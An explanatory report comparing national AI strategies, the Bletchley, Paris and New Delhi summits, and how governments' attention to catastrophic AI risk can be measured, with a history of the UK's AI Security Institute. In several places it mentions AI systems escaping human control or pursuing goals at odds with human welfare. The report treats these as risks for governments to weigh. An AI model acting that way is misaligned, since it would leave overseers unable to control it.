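# Accelerationist and safety-oriented national AI strategies, and why governments differ in their focus on AI risk

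## What do accelerationist and safety-oriented mean in national AI strategy?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union. They warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fifteen months later, France hosted a later summit in the same series in Paris, called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Companies and researchers had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence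 think tank RUSI by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of the AI safety community. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement.

National AI strategies divide mainly over whether reducing catastrophic risk justifies slowing AI down. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, a threat to humanity's survival or future. A safety-oriented government prioritizes assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, even if this somewhat slows AI development or adoption. An accelerationist government holds that the state should speed up the development and adoption of AI, and that the risks do not justify measures that slow them. The positions conflict only over measures that cause delay, such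 as a compulsory test before a company may release a model. Almost any minister will say they want AI progress to be both fast and safe, so a government's decisions on these measures reveal its position.

### Effective accelerationism and the milder kind

"Accelerationist" also refers to an ideology that few governments that favour AI subscribe to. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began among pseudonymous Twitter users in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and whose adherents have long urged caution over AI. In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published an early statement of e/acc's principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out what they called a physics-first view. Beff Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer, as Tech Policy Press notes in an essay hostile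 to the movement.

The accelerationist argument starts from the claim that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On this account, life does this better than dead matter, and intelligence helps life do it better still. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to the organisations that make most use of them. The argument also relies on a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem in which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Regulators, on this view, have only crude models of a chaotic system and tend to suppress variance to make the system easier to control, while markets preserve it. Governments should therefore let the market find out what a new technology is good for, and humanity should follow the "will of the universe" towards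 larger and smarter civilisations. Beff Jezos adds that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expects that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics favours to what people should want. One reader objected in a comment on the post, giving the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem is due to have her nutrients back. Fisher's theorem does not support this step, because it describes how fast a population adapts and does not guarantee that humans will benefit. The founders more or less accept this. They respond to the fear that machines will displace humanity partly by calling attachment to the human form parochial, and it is hard to imagine an elected government making that argument to its voters.

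The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, offered a version that politicians could use. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) counts Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" but insists that the machines work for people. His central claim about AI is that it could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down kills people. He calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also lists the slogans of what he considers a six-decade campaign against technology, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

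The claim about lives is sound, but it leaves out the lives that delay might save. Suppose a year's delay leads to L deaths but lowers by p the probability of a catastrophe that would kill N people. The delay saves lives on balance if p × N is greater than L. With a million deaths from delay and eight billion lives at stake (figures chosen only for illustration), the break-even value of p is one in 8,000. The case for delay therefore depends on whether catastrophe is a real possibility and whether delay by one country or company would make it less likely. Andreessen regards the fears as unwarranted, which makes him a risk-sceptical actor, meaning a person, company or group that argues publicly that catastrophic risk from AI is remote, exaggerated or a poor basis for policy.

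Most governments that favour AI hold a much milder view, commonly called "pro-innovation". It is hard to infer much from the label alone, because the countries at Bletchley endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation in the same document in which they warned of catastrophe. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement of February 2025, according to the list published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. They put access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment first and gave safety one short paragraph. But the statement was not accelerationist in Andreessen's sense, because the signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration and invoked the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are on Andreessen's list of enemy slogans.

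The French case for speed rested instead on technological sovereignty, a state's ability to develop or obtain key technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. In *AI*, a 2023 article for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Rignell described a plan to spend €40 million of public money on shared models, data and evaluation tools, and judged some effort of this kind necessary for France to avoid relying on a few American and Chinese firms. Sovereignty policies tend to favour challenger firms, domestic companies such as France's Mistral that build their own models but trail the leaders. They often also favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Rignell called the overall strategy laissez-faire because it put catching up ahead of safety. Yet public spending to build up a national industry is a form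 of top-down steering, which the e/acc writers distrust on principle.

Donald Trump's second administration has come closer to the ideology than any other government, mainly through three officials: David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the White House's "AI and crypto czar", his colleague Sriram Krishnan, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. When Trump launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for the "accelerationists" and described Sacks as their leader in Washington. That November, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a shadow network of effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025). These officials share Andreessen's opponents and his preference for fast development with light regulation, but people can hold that preference without accepting the ideology's theory of entropy.

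The resemblance has also faded. Sacks left the post in 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, of which Andreessen is also a member, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of Sacks. Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Also in June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), this in effect created a licensing regime. Such a regime is at odds with the e/acc texts.

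### Catastrophic risk, present harms and national security

Governments that worry about AI differ in which risks concern them. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, disinformation or fraud. The signatories at Bletchley addressed bias, privacy and deceptive content in one passage and the dangers of frontier models in the next, and a government can easily take up one and leave the other. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, named the threats as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, a list that did not include loss of control over advanced AI.

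China is harder to classify, because its government regulated AI partly to protect itself. Rignell lists rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI in July 2023, and attributes them mainly to a wish to control what content circulates within the country. Having many AI rules is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a government fears catastrophe. Rignell adds, however, that more senior decision-makers in the Communist Party were by then also seriously considering existential risk.

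National security and catastrophic risk overlap only partly. Defence ministries and safety researchers are equally concerned about a model that helps someone design a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Security officials are less familiar with loss of control, which can happen without an enemy. The American measures of June 2026 fit a national security approach. Axios traces part of the White House's concern to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Britain also cited security in Paris, where it declined to sign partly because the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

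Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that speakers in Paris called existential risk science fiction from the opening address onwards, and that discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". The summit's written statement covers those harms somewhat more fully, with passages on inequality, working conditions and the integrity of information. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for a second Bletchley, and his disappointment affects his account.

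### Two scales

Promoting AI and guarding against its catastrophic risks are separate activities, with separate budgets and often separate ministries. A government can do much or little of either, so a single scale from speed to caution doesn't capture how governments differ. Some measures serve both purposes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone gives the example of using AI to develop vaccines, which is good for innovation and would also reduce the harm from an attack with an engineered pathogen. She makes a similar case for government teams that monitor what AI can do, since economics ministries want that information as much as security services do.

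Britain in 2023 scored high on both promoting AI and guarding against its risks. Within a few months, Rishi Sunak's government promised flexible, pro-innovation regulation, put £100 million into a task force on safe foundation models, and announced the summit. France in February 2025 scored high on promoting AI and low on guarding against its risks.

France has since moved up the second scale without moving down the first. On 9 November 2026, Macron convened governments and AI companies, which agreed to a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), committing them to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, and reported that the French safety group CeSIA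 complained that the text lacks teeth. Just over three weeks later, Macron was pressing for faster spending, as reported in Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). These acts are compatible when scored on two scales, though on a single scale they would look like a second change of mind within a month. A voluntary declaration earns at most a modest score on the second scale.

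Examples of states that do little to promote AI are harder to find. The Holy See guards without promoting. It has no AI industry to build, and *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025, says that the existential risk some researchers see in autonomous weapons demands serious attention. The Holy See is very small, but there is no obvious larger example. Eritrea is low on both scales. It signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Paris statement, and it has no publicly known AI programme of any significant size. Nearly all governments with real weight in AI promote it, and they differ mostly in how much they also guard against its risks.

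Even a government that scores high on guarding against AI risk can have mixed motives. Rignell described a "trilemma" in which leading states want to win the technology race, write the world's rules for AI and take precautions against it, all at the same time. A government may host a safety summit because it fears the technology or because hosting lets it shape the rules, and these motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

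Two instruments of guarding come up constantly in this field:

- An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United States announced one at Bletchley to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023), and that work now falls to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
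- The EU AI Act is a European Union law, in force since August 2024, that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. It applies in France as in every member state, but it does not bind the British government.

### The summits

"Safety" disappeared from the official title after the first meeting. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the names of the first three meetings.

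- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park: AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024, Seoul: AI Seoul Summit. It kept to the Bletchley agenda, and more companies presented safety frameworks for their models.
- 10–11 February 2025, Paris: AI Action Summit.
- February 2026, New Delhi: AI Impact Summit, the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out. Nolan describes five days of meetings, while NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government site, gives the dates as 18–19 February.

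Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, anticipated the change of emphasis in Paris, warning in July 2024 that France, as the next host, was a "bump in the road" for the momentum that Bletchley had given to work on misuse and loss of control. In New Delhi, the United States and China were both among the 86 countries that endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Paris Call of November 2026 is not part of the summit series, since Macron convened that meeting himself, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The next summit in the series is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, for which the Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust",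 according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

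## Which governments focus on AI risk, and how can that be measured?

A government's position on AI risk can be measured by what its officials write and say, what it spends on testing and research, what its laws require, which models it can examine, and which international agreements it signs. These five measures often give different results, and some require more of a government than others. A minister can give a speech in an afternoon, whereas a law that makes companies test their models takes years to pass and may drive away investment. Because accelerationist and safety-oriented governments disagree over policies that cause delay, the acts that require more of a government deserve more weight.

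### Official texts

Texts are the easiest evidence to compare across many countries. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their scoring does not depend on keywords, so strategies that use different vocabulary can still score alike. They combined the scores into two composites. The first measures the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. The second measures how much weight a strategy puts on delivery, which covers growth, innovation, public services and data.

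They then sorted the countries into four clusters. The United States is in a growth-oriented cluster with Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh. France, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia are in a cluster that leans towards ethics and regulation. China, India, Japan and Singapore are in a cluster whose strategies stress the economy and the public sector. The few remaining countries, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, touch only lightly on any of the themes.

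On this map, France looks cautious and Britain looks similar to the United States, roughly the reverse of how the two governments behaved at their own summits. The most likely reason is that none of the eight themes is catastrophic risk. A strategy with many safeguards against biased hiring software scores high on ethics, but concern about engineered pathogens has no theme of its own. A country's position also depends on which document is analyzed. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they acknowledge that the White House's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on the map.

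*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African governments, comes closer to the question because it codes for safety directly. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. Iluobe and Selvan coded every document by hand because they judged the collection too small and too mixed for statistical text analysis. They distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers harms such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the erosion of democratic control and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

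All thirteen national strategies put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high on safety, and six others scored low. The safety content overwhelmingly concerned immediate harms, so even a high score is little evidence of attention to catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the explanation that safety is a luxury good, which poor countries will want once they have electricity and clinics, but they point out that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already occur in Africa.

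Nine countries appear in both of their tables, which allows a comparison between speeches and written strategies. Safety scored lower in speeches than in the written strategy in four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) and higher only in South Africa. Ethiopia has the widest gap, with a medium-to-high score for its strategy and a low one for its speeches. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Officials and consultants write strategies partly for foreign readers and donors, so what a leader says at home may be a better guide to priorities. However, the sample is small, and the method section doesn't describe any check on whether two coders would have agreed.

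Even where governments use the same word, they may not mean the same thing by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and measured which words appear near "safety". They moved a window of 15 words along each text and counted how often two words fell inside it together. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both, the strength of the link is

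ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y).

The score is 0 if two words appear together only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always appear together. In the EU texts, the word most closely linked to safety was "health", at 0.52. In the American texts, it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, where the single word *anquan* means both safety and security, it was "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers regulate different things under the same name: the EU a product to certify, the US a system to optimise, and China a part of the social order.

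The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Different neighbours for a word show different drafting habits, but officials with different habits can still test the same model for the same danger. The American texts also include a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked, so the American result partly describes a previous government. The study does rule out the crudest method, counting how often a government says "safety".

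Of the governments compared below, Britain talks most explicitly about losing control over AI. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he cited a letter from the country's AI Security Institute warning that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems. His office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), reports that he demanded that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

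### Money and staff

Government spending is harder to fake than public statements, but it is easy to misread. The AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak announced at Bletchley, had £360 million in government funding and roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total headcount is probably higher. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

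The British and American figures are not directly comparable, because the American one covers a single year and the British one has no stated period. At May's exchange rate, £360 million is about $480 million, or 48 times the American $10 million. If the British money had to last four years, it would amount to $120 million a year, still twelve times the American sum. Britain's figure is larger even though its share of the AI industry is smaller.

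No such sum is possible for France. Two interviewees in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explain that the country's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) has no legal personality. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's tasks are to evaluate how reliable models are, secure advanced models and support regulation. LNE also says it has done more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, but these cover language, images and robotics over 15 years, and its engineers may divide their time between frontier models and robots. France could therefore be doing more than a search for its "safety budget" would show, or much less than the number of bodies in INESIA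 suggests. Comparable figures are just as hard to find for the Chinese and Indian institutes, and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act on general-purpose models.

Budget labels also make spending on AI risk hard to measure. Burnham's office said the autumn budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million would be about a quarter of that, and much of the rest is ordinary computer security. The same package contains £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give this laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, so companies whose models the state tests are also subsidising the state's defences.

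Promised money may also be hard to trace. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, looked for the €655 million that the French prime minister had promised for AI in June and could not clearly find it in the draft budget for 2027, although the government had created a dedicated authority called ARIANE. An earlier report by the Court of Auditors, carried by the government information site Vie publique, criticised the patchy tracking of the budget for the first phase of the national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022. The report put state spending on that phase at €1.3 billion. Most of that money went to research, and the total is not evidence of concern about catastrophe.

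A fairer test compares what a government spends on guarding against AI risk with what it spends on promoting AI. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The plan is worth about three times the £360 million behind the institute in May. Britain takes catastrophic risk more seriously than most governments, but it still spends much more on developing its AI industry than on guarding against that risk.

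### Law and access to models

A government's laws are the most direct evidence of whether it will accept delays to AI development. But the number of rules is a poor measure of its focus on AI risk, as China's rules on content show. A law can also come from another level of government. The EU's AI Act binds France, but it is what 27 governments and the European Parliament could agree on, and France alone might not have passed it. A government without an AI law can use an older law instead, as the American government did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic.

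Britain has no AI statute and has shown little hurry to write one. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, and she answered that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach had had its day (exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief). The institute does not mainly test for present harms like this one, but her point also applies to catastrophic harms, because the institute could find a dangerous flaw and have no means of stopping the release.

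The British institute can at least test leading models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days later. The institute's staff say they have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. But they get no information on how developers train the models, and they keep much of their research private.

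The institute's access to models depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that no law obliges a company to share a model with the institute, and describes its access as under threat. A developer may grant access because it wants free testing from a respected laboratory or good relations with a foreign government. The leading companies are American and choose whom to invite, so France, India and China could care just as much about frontier models and still see none of them early. Access is therefore a good measure of what a government can know about risk, but a weak measure of how much it worries. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, whether or not the developer is willing.

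### Signatures abroad

International declarations on AI are easy to sign, and there are many of them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists frameworks and principles from the OECD and UNESCO among many efforts that can seem incoherent. Almost none are binding. Signing the Bletchley Declaration committed a government to little beyond further talks. To get 86 countries to endorse the New Delhi text, its drafters will have removed whatever any large country disliked.

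Refusals to sign are somewhat more informative than signatures, but they need careful interpretation because governments can refuse for different reasons. Scoring the British and American refusals at the Paris summit alike would group a government that wanted more on national security in the declaration with one whose vice-president used his speech to attack excessive regulation.

Working arrangements between institutes are better evidence, because they take up staff time. Britain has agreements with CAISI and Singapore's institute, and it coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham has said he will share the British institute's expertise with other countries, and he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027.

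### Six governments compared

| | Official texts | Institute's money and staff | Law | Access to frontier models | Bletchley 2023 / Paris 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Explicit on loss of control; latest strategy growth-oriented | £360m (period not stated) plus £120m promised in October 2026; 100+ technical staff | No AI statute | Early, by agreement; had Mythos | Signed / refused |
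| France | Played catastrophic risk down in 2025; convened the Paris Call in November 2026 | No separate figure; staff of four existing bodies | EU AI Act | No early access to Mythos; legal powers lie with the Commission | Signed / signed as host |
| EU | Safety as health, rights and product rules | AI Office; no comparable figure | AI Act | Commission can demand it | Signed / signed |
| United States | Growth first in 2025; more on security in 2026 | About $10m in 2026; no comparable staff figure | No federal statute on frontier AI; export controls used in June 2026 | Leading developers at home | Signed / refused |
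| China | Safety tied to social stability | Has an institute; no comparable figure | Binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Domestic models, through filing and testing | Signed / signed |
| India | Economy and public services first | Has an institute; no comparable figure | No AI statute | No early access to Mythos | Signed / signed |

No government ranks first on every measure. The EU and China would rank highest on law, Britain would rank highest on money or early access, and all six governments would be nearly tied on signatures.

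### China and India

China has the kind of control over AI that a safety-oriented government might want, but uses it largely to restrict what citizens can read. Companies must test generative AI systems and file them with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, the kind of delay that accelerationists oppose. In Guo and Zhang's network of Chinese terms, the most influential concepts concern generated content and its labelling, and testing and filing appear close to *anquan*. The state also promotes AI strongly, and the German research institute GIGA counts China among the autocracies that are integrating AI with military and surveillance capabilities. Yet China signed the warning at Bletchley, and senior party figures have taken existential risk seriously. Regulators who already inspect models for forbidden speech could use the same system to inspect them for help with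 weapons, so China's position on catastrophic risk could change quickly with little outward sign.

India's government has shown less interest in accelerationist ideology or catastrophic risk. Its strategy falls in the same cluster as China's and Japan's because it concentrates on the economy and public services. When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the organisers arranged the programme around people, planet and progress, and gave "safe and trusted AI" one of seven working groups. India has also set up a safety institute, though in December 2024 the opposition MP Derek O'Brien was already asking whether ministers saw it as an adviser rather than a regulator (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). India would fall near the speed end of a scale from speed to caution, but that placement would misrepresent its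 motives. The Indian case for AI, much like the African one, is about catching up and sharing the benefits, and a government can make that case without having any view on whether frontier AI might escape control.

### The British and French puzzle

The difference between Britain and France is the hardest to explain, because the two countries have similar populations and wealth. Since 2023, Britain's leaders have talked more about catastrophic risk than France's, and have spent some money on the issue. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that when Burnham's government abolished the science and technology department in July 2026, it moved the AI Security Institute into the prime minister's office and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, to the business ministry. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. But the bill he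 promised on 30 November, the day he spoke of a tipping point, concerns cyber security. It will require hospitals, energy firms and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and isn't meant to govern how companies build advanced AI.

French leaders spent the 2025 summit on investment, and France has no central body for AI governance, according to Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch study from April. Yet a Paris developer of the most capable models is legally required to assess and reduce severe risks, whereas a London developer is required to do so only if it sells into the EU. France is also trying to build a reputation in AI safety. Its national institute published its first work on 7 December 2026, and Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described this as an attempt to gain influence in the field by a country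 far behind the United States and China in making models.

Part of the difference between Britain and France depends on who chose each measure. The British government chose to create its institute and not to pass a statute. France shares its AI law with the 26 other EU members, so the law binds French companies but only partly reflects what French ministers want. Apart from EU law, neither country has a law on frontier AI, and Britain leads France on public statements about AI risk, visible spending and access to models for testing. This doesn't explain why Britain worried earlier and more, or why a government that believes AI could escape human control still leaves its testers dependent on the companies' consent.

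## How did the United Kingdom come to prioritise AI risk?

The British government acknowledged the danger of losing control over AI in a national plan two years before it hosted a summit on the subject. In September 2021, Boris Johnson's government published the *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of the strategy concerns investment, skills and light regulation, but near the end the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and it is non-aligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

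The declaration led to little action at first. Ministers listed ten actions on governance, and only the last two dealt with long-term risks. The Office for AI, a small unit of officials, would coordinate assessments of these risks across departments, and the government would work with security officials and researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither action came with a budget or a legal duty. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the government's main regulatory concerns in 2021 were still bias, opaque systems and lost jobs.

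British politicians had raised the larger worry before, also without acting on it. Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". In 2018, a House of Lords committee had concluded that the real risks were far more mundane than superintelligent machines, though it also proposed holding a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. In July 2022, ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", which a regulator could take as permission to ignore loss of control if they thought it was hypothetical.

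### The white paper of March 2023

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His government inherited a promise to publish a white paper on AI regulation. The paper was already most of a year late, and the government published it in March 2023. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, justified its approach partly by Brexit, arguing that Britain, having left the EU, was free to choose rules that would make it an AI superpower.

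Under the white paper, existing regulators would each supervise the use of AI in their own field. The medicines regulator would oversee diagnostic software, for example, and the financial regulator would oversee automated lending. The government would not create a new regulator or set rules for the models themselves. It acknowledged that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, might not fit this scheme, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" because regulation could stifle innovation.

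That left a gap at the development stage, where catastrophic risk would arise. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, the danger exists as soon as a developer has trained it, before any hospital or bank uses it. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee, called the plan "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

The government also promised £100 million that spring for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its stated purposes were to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and to spread the use of safe and reliable models. Ministers therefore committed the money that later paid for the state's work on AI safety largely as industrial policy, before Sunak made catastrophic risk a priority.

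### The turn of spring 2023

In May 2023, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the four discussed how severe the existential risk from AI was, and the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. On 30 May, all three executives signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced the summit, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of worldwide rules on AI safety as well as the place where people developed the ideas behind them.

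Sunak also changed the taskforce's leadership and focus. The new head, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had warned against the race to build artificial general intelligence and had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The government then renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, which kept its £100 million but now worked mainly on safety. Hogarth could recruit from a British community that had studied AI risk for years.

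These decisions came only about three months after the white paper. AI models hadn't changed much in that time, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model that alarmed many of the letter-writers, before the white paper came out. The bigger change was in who was giving the warnings. It is harder for a prime minister to dismiss predictions of disaster from people who build AI and stand to profit from it than from a philosopher.

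The executives' advice also served their companies' interests. A summit and voluntary tests would cost the companies much less than a licensing law, and a reputation for building immensely powerful technology can help a company raise money. The executives could sincerely fear the danger and still favour the remedy that cost their companies least. Their interest in that remedy helps explain why the British government took up their warning so much faster than it took up regulation.

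### Bletchley and the institute

Sunak gave his reasons most fully in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, the week before the summit. He said that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that even the developers did not fully understand the models, so the state should not leave these companies "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because the government could not write sensible laws for something that it, too, did not yet fully understand.

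A UK government discussion paper on the future risks of frontier AI gave this position some intellectual support. It set out five scenarios for 2030 and argued that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, regardless of whether it counts as artificial general intelligence. This was a more practical way of stating the problem than the 2021 strategy's, because a laboratory can test whether today's model will write malicious code or explain how to culture a virus, while nobody can test whether a future superintelligence will be aligned. On this view, a government that wants to know the risk needs people who can run such tests.

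Conservatives argued more about whom to invite to the Bletchley summit than about its agenda. Critics of Beijing did not want China there, while Sunak's advisers believed that an agreement without China would mean much less. China attended and signed the declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. That warning set Bletchley apart from all earlier intergovernmental meetings on AI.

At the summit, leading companies also accepted that governments should have a role in testing their frontier models, as PoliticsHome reported. The governments agreed to meet again and to set up an international panel of experts to report regularly on the science. The panel's work became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Reporting to Parliament a week later, ministers still presented risk as part of the case for growth, arguing that Britain had to tackle the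 dangers of AI to seize its benefits (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Its job was to test advanced systems to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It could publish findings and advise ministers, but it could not stop a release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a new government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that this one "moves as quickly as a tech startup". His praise is relevant evidence because the institute's access depended on companies finding it competent, though a company might be less generous towards a tester that could block its products.

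Some people in Britain thought Sunak had gone too far. In early 2024, the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee argued that a narrow focus on safety risked leaving Britain behind, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, called for a "proportionate and practical" approach to risk, according to Tech Monitor. The criticism surprised industry observers, since Britain had passed no AI law that could have held anyone back. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, instead accused Sunak of doing too little, mocking him as an "inaction man" who had told the public about threats to their way of life and then declined to legislate.

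By February 2024, the government had moved a little closer to Kyle's position. In its response to the white paper consultation, it predicted that all countries would eventually want binding measures on the most capable general-purpose systems, but it still did not propose any.

### Why Sunak did it

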